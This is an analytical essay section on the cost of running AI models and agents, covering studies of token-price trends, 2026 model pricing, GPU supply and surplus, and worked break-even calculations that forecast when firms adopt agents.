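The price of AI can appear to be rising or falling, depending on what you hold constant. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens used by the price per token. The cost of reaching a given score fell about fivefold to tenfold a year, but the cost of running the newest leading models rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning before answering.

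They estimate that better algorithms cut costs about threefold each year, and that cheaper hardware and stronger competition account for the rest of the decline. How fast costs fell also depended on the level of performance. On a test of difficult science questions, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, but the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. An older Epoch AI estimate, from 2025, ranged from ninefold to 900-fold a year. Epoch AI has since said that this estimate is not ideal evidence because it doesn't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

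*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that the price per token halves every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, with almost no trend for the most advanced. These declines are slower than the ones Gundlach and colleagues found, partly because the models in each class keep improving, so a buyer gets more for each token. Models that reason at length cost 31.5 times as much per token, on average, as those that don't.

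Anthropic's prices in 2026 show both trends. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 was soon cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. In September, Anthropic kept the same basic price for Fable 5.1 but cut the charge for rereading already processed text by 75 per cent, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That matters for long-running agents, which reread the same files many times.

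The price per token then fell by a fifth in November with Fable 5.2. Yet CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud costs, reports that a finished task at maximum effort cost about twice as much as it did with Fable 5.1. If both figures are right, Fable 5.2 used about two and a half times as many tokens per task. A firm whose invoices don't need maximum effort can ignore that increase.

### Is there enough computing power?

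A chip shortage can limit use even when the listed price looks affordable, because providers may restrict how much each customer can buy. By late 2026, though, a shortage was a poor explanation for slow adoption in the United States. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. According to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh, SpaceX cut the rent on Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some start-ups had rented more computing power than they could use. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, says they had signed long contracts when chips were scarce and had to keep paying while their servers sat idle between training runs.

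Supply is also growing fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But a price cut caused by a glut can reverse once demand catches up, whereas a more efficient algorithm stays efficient. Forecasters should therefore be wary of assuming that the price falls of November 2026 will continue in later years.

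In China, chips were still scarce. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that black-market racks of Nvidia's B300 chips cost as much as $2.8 million and that Chinese firms were finding it harder to rent chips abroad. The same prediction could therefore fail for different reasons in Shanghai and Chicago.

### How to recognise a cost barrier

If cost is the obstacle, use should rise soon after the system gets cheaper or somebody subsidises it. The best evidence would come from a vendor that gave randomly chosen firms a discount on the same agent. Ordinary price cuts are harder to interpret because they often arrive with a better model. If firms used Fable 5.1 more than its predecessor, the reason may have been cheaper rereading or better coding. Axios presents the price cut as an answer to customers' concerns, which suggests that some of them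 cared about cost.

Firms should also start using agents where labour is most expensive. Suppose an agent costs $40 per attempt, succeeds 90 per cent of the time and does a task that takes a worker an hour. The worker needs ten minutes to check each attempt and redoes the task if the agent fails. If the worker costs $50 an hour, using the agent costs $53.33 on average, so the firm keeps the worker on the task. If the worker costs $150 an hour, using the agent costs $80 and saves the firm $70. As the price of agents falls, their use should spread to cheaper labour. Rising wages should have the same effect, as they did with tractors.

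This second sign is weaker, because expensive workers differ from cheaper ones in ways other than pay. Programmers are well paid and took up agents early, but agents were also unusually good at programming, and programmers could install them without much help. If cost were the main reason for early adoption, well-paid programmers should have adopted the same agent sooner than badly paid ones doing similar work.

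### From a price trend to a new date

Once a forecaster has identified a cost barrier, the break-even rule gives the price to wait for. Suppose that in December 2026 an agent can write a report on a firm's spending that would take an accountant four hours and cost $200. Each attempt costs $1,000, the agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and checking costs $25. Having the accountant redo the failures adds an average of $20 per report. Checking and redoing therefore take up $45 of the $200, so the price of an attempt has to fall to $155 for the agent to break even.

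The starting price is 6.45 times the target, so by the earlier formula the wait is log 6.45 / log *r* years, where *r* is the factor by which the price falls each year. The table uses the range of *r* from Gundlach and colleagues' main results, along with their slowest case. It assumes that integration takes a year and that firms start it only when the agent breaks even.

| Yearly fall in price | Agent breaks even | Firms have it working |
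|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | Autumn 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| Fivefold | Early 2028 | Early 2029 |
| 1.7-fold | Mid-2030 | Mid-2031 |

A firm also has to recover what it spends on integration. If integration costs $100,000 and the firm expects to produce 2,000 reports with the agent, it needs to save $50 on each, so the price per report has to fall to $105. If the price falls fivefold each year, this delays the break-even date by only about three months. A firm that expects to produce 600 reports would spend $167 per report on integration, which is more than the agent could save even if it were free.

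In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 to do so. If the price fell tenfold each year, it would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI warns that the fall may slow, because very small models may never make good general agents. It also warns that cheap models may look better on benchmarks than they are at real work. Even so, the trend supports Narayanan's view, in his exchange with Cotra, that cost barriers would not last long.

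Falling prices reduce only the running cost, however. In the one-hour task at the start, where the agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time, it would lose money at any price if checking took more than 36 minutes. In that case, the agent would become profitable only if it failed less often or its work were quicker to check, so price trends can't be used to predict when that will happen.
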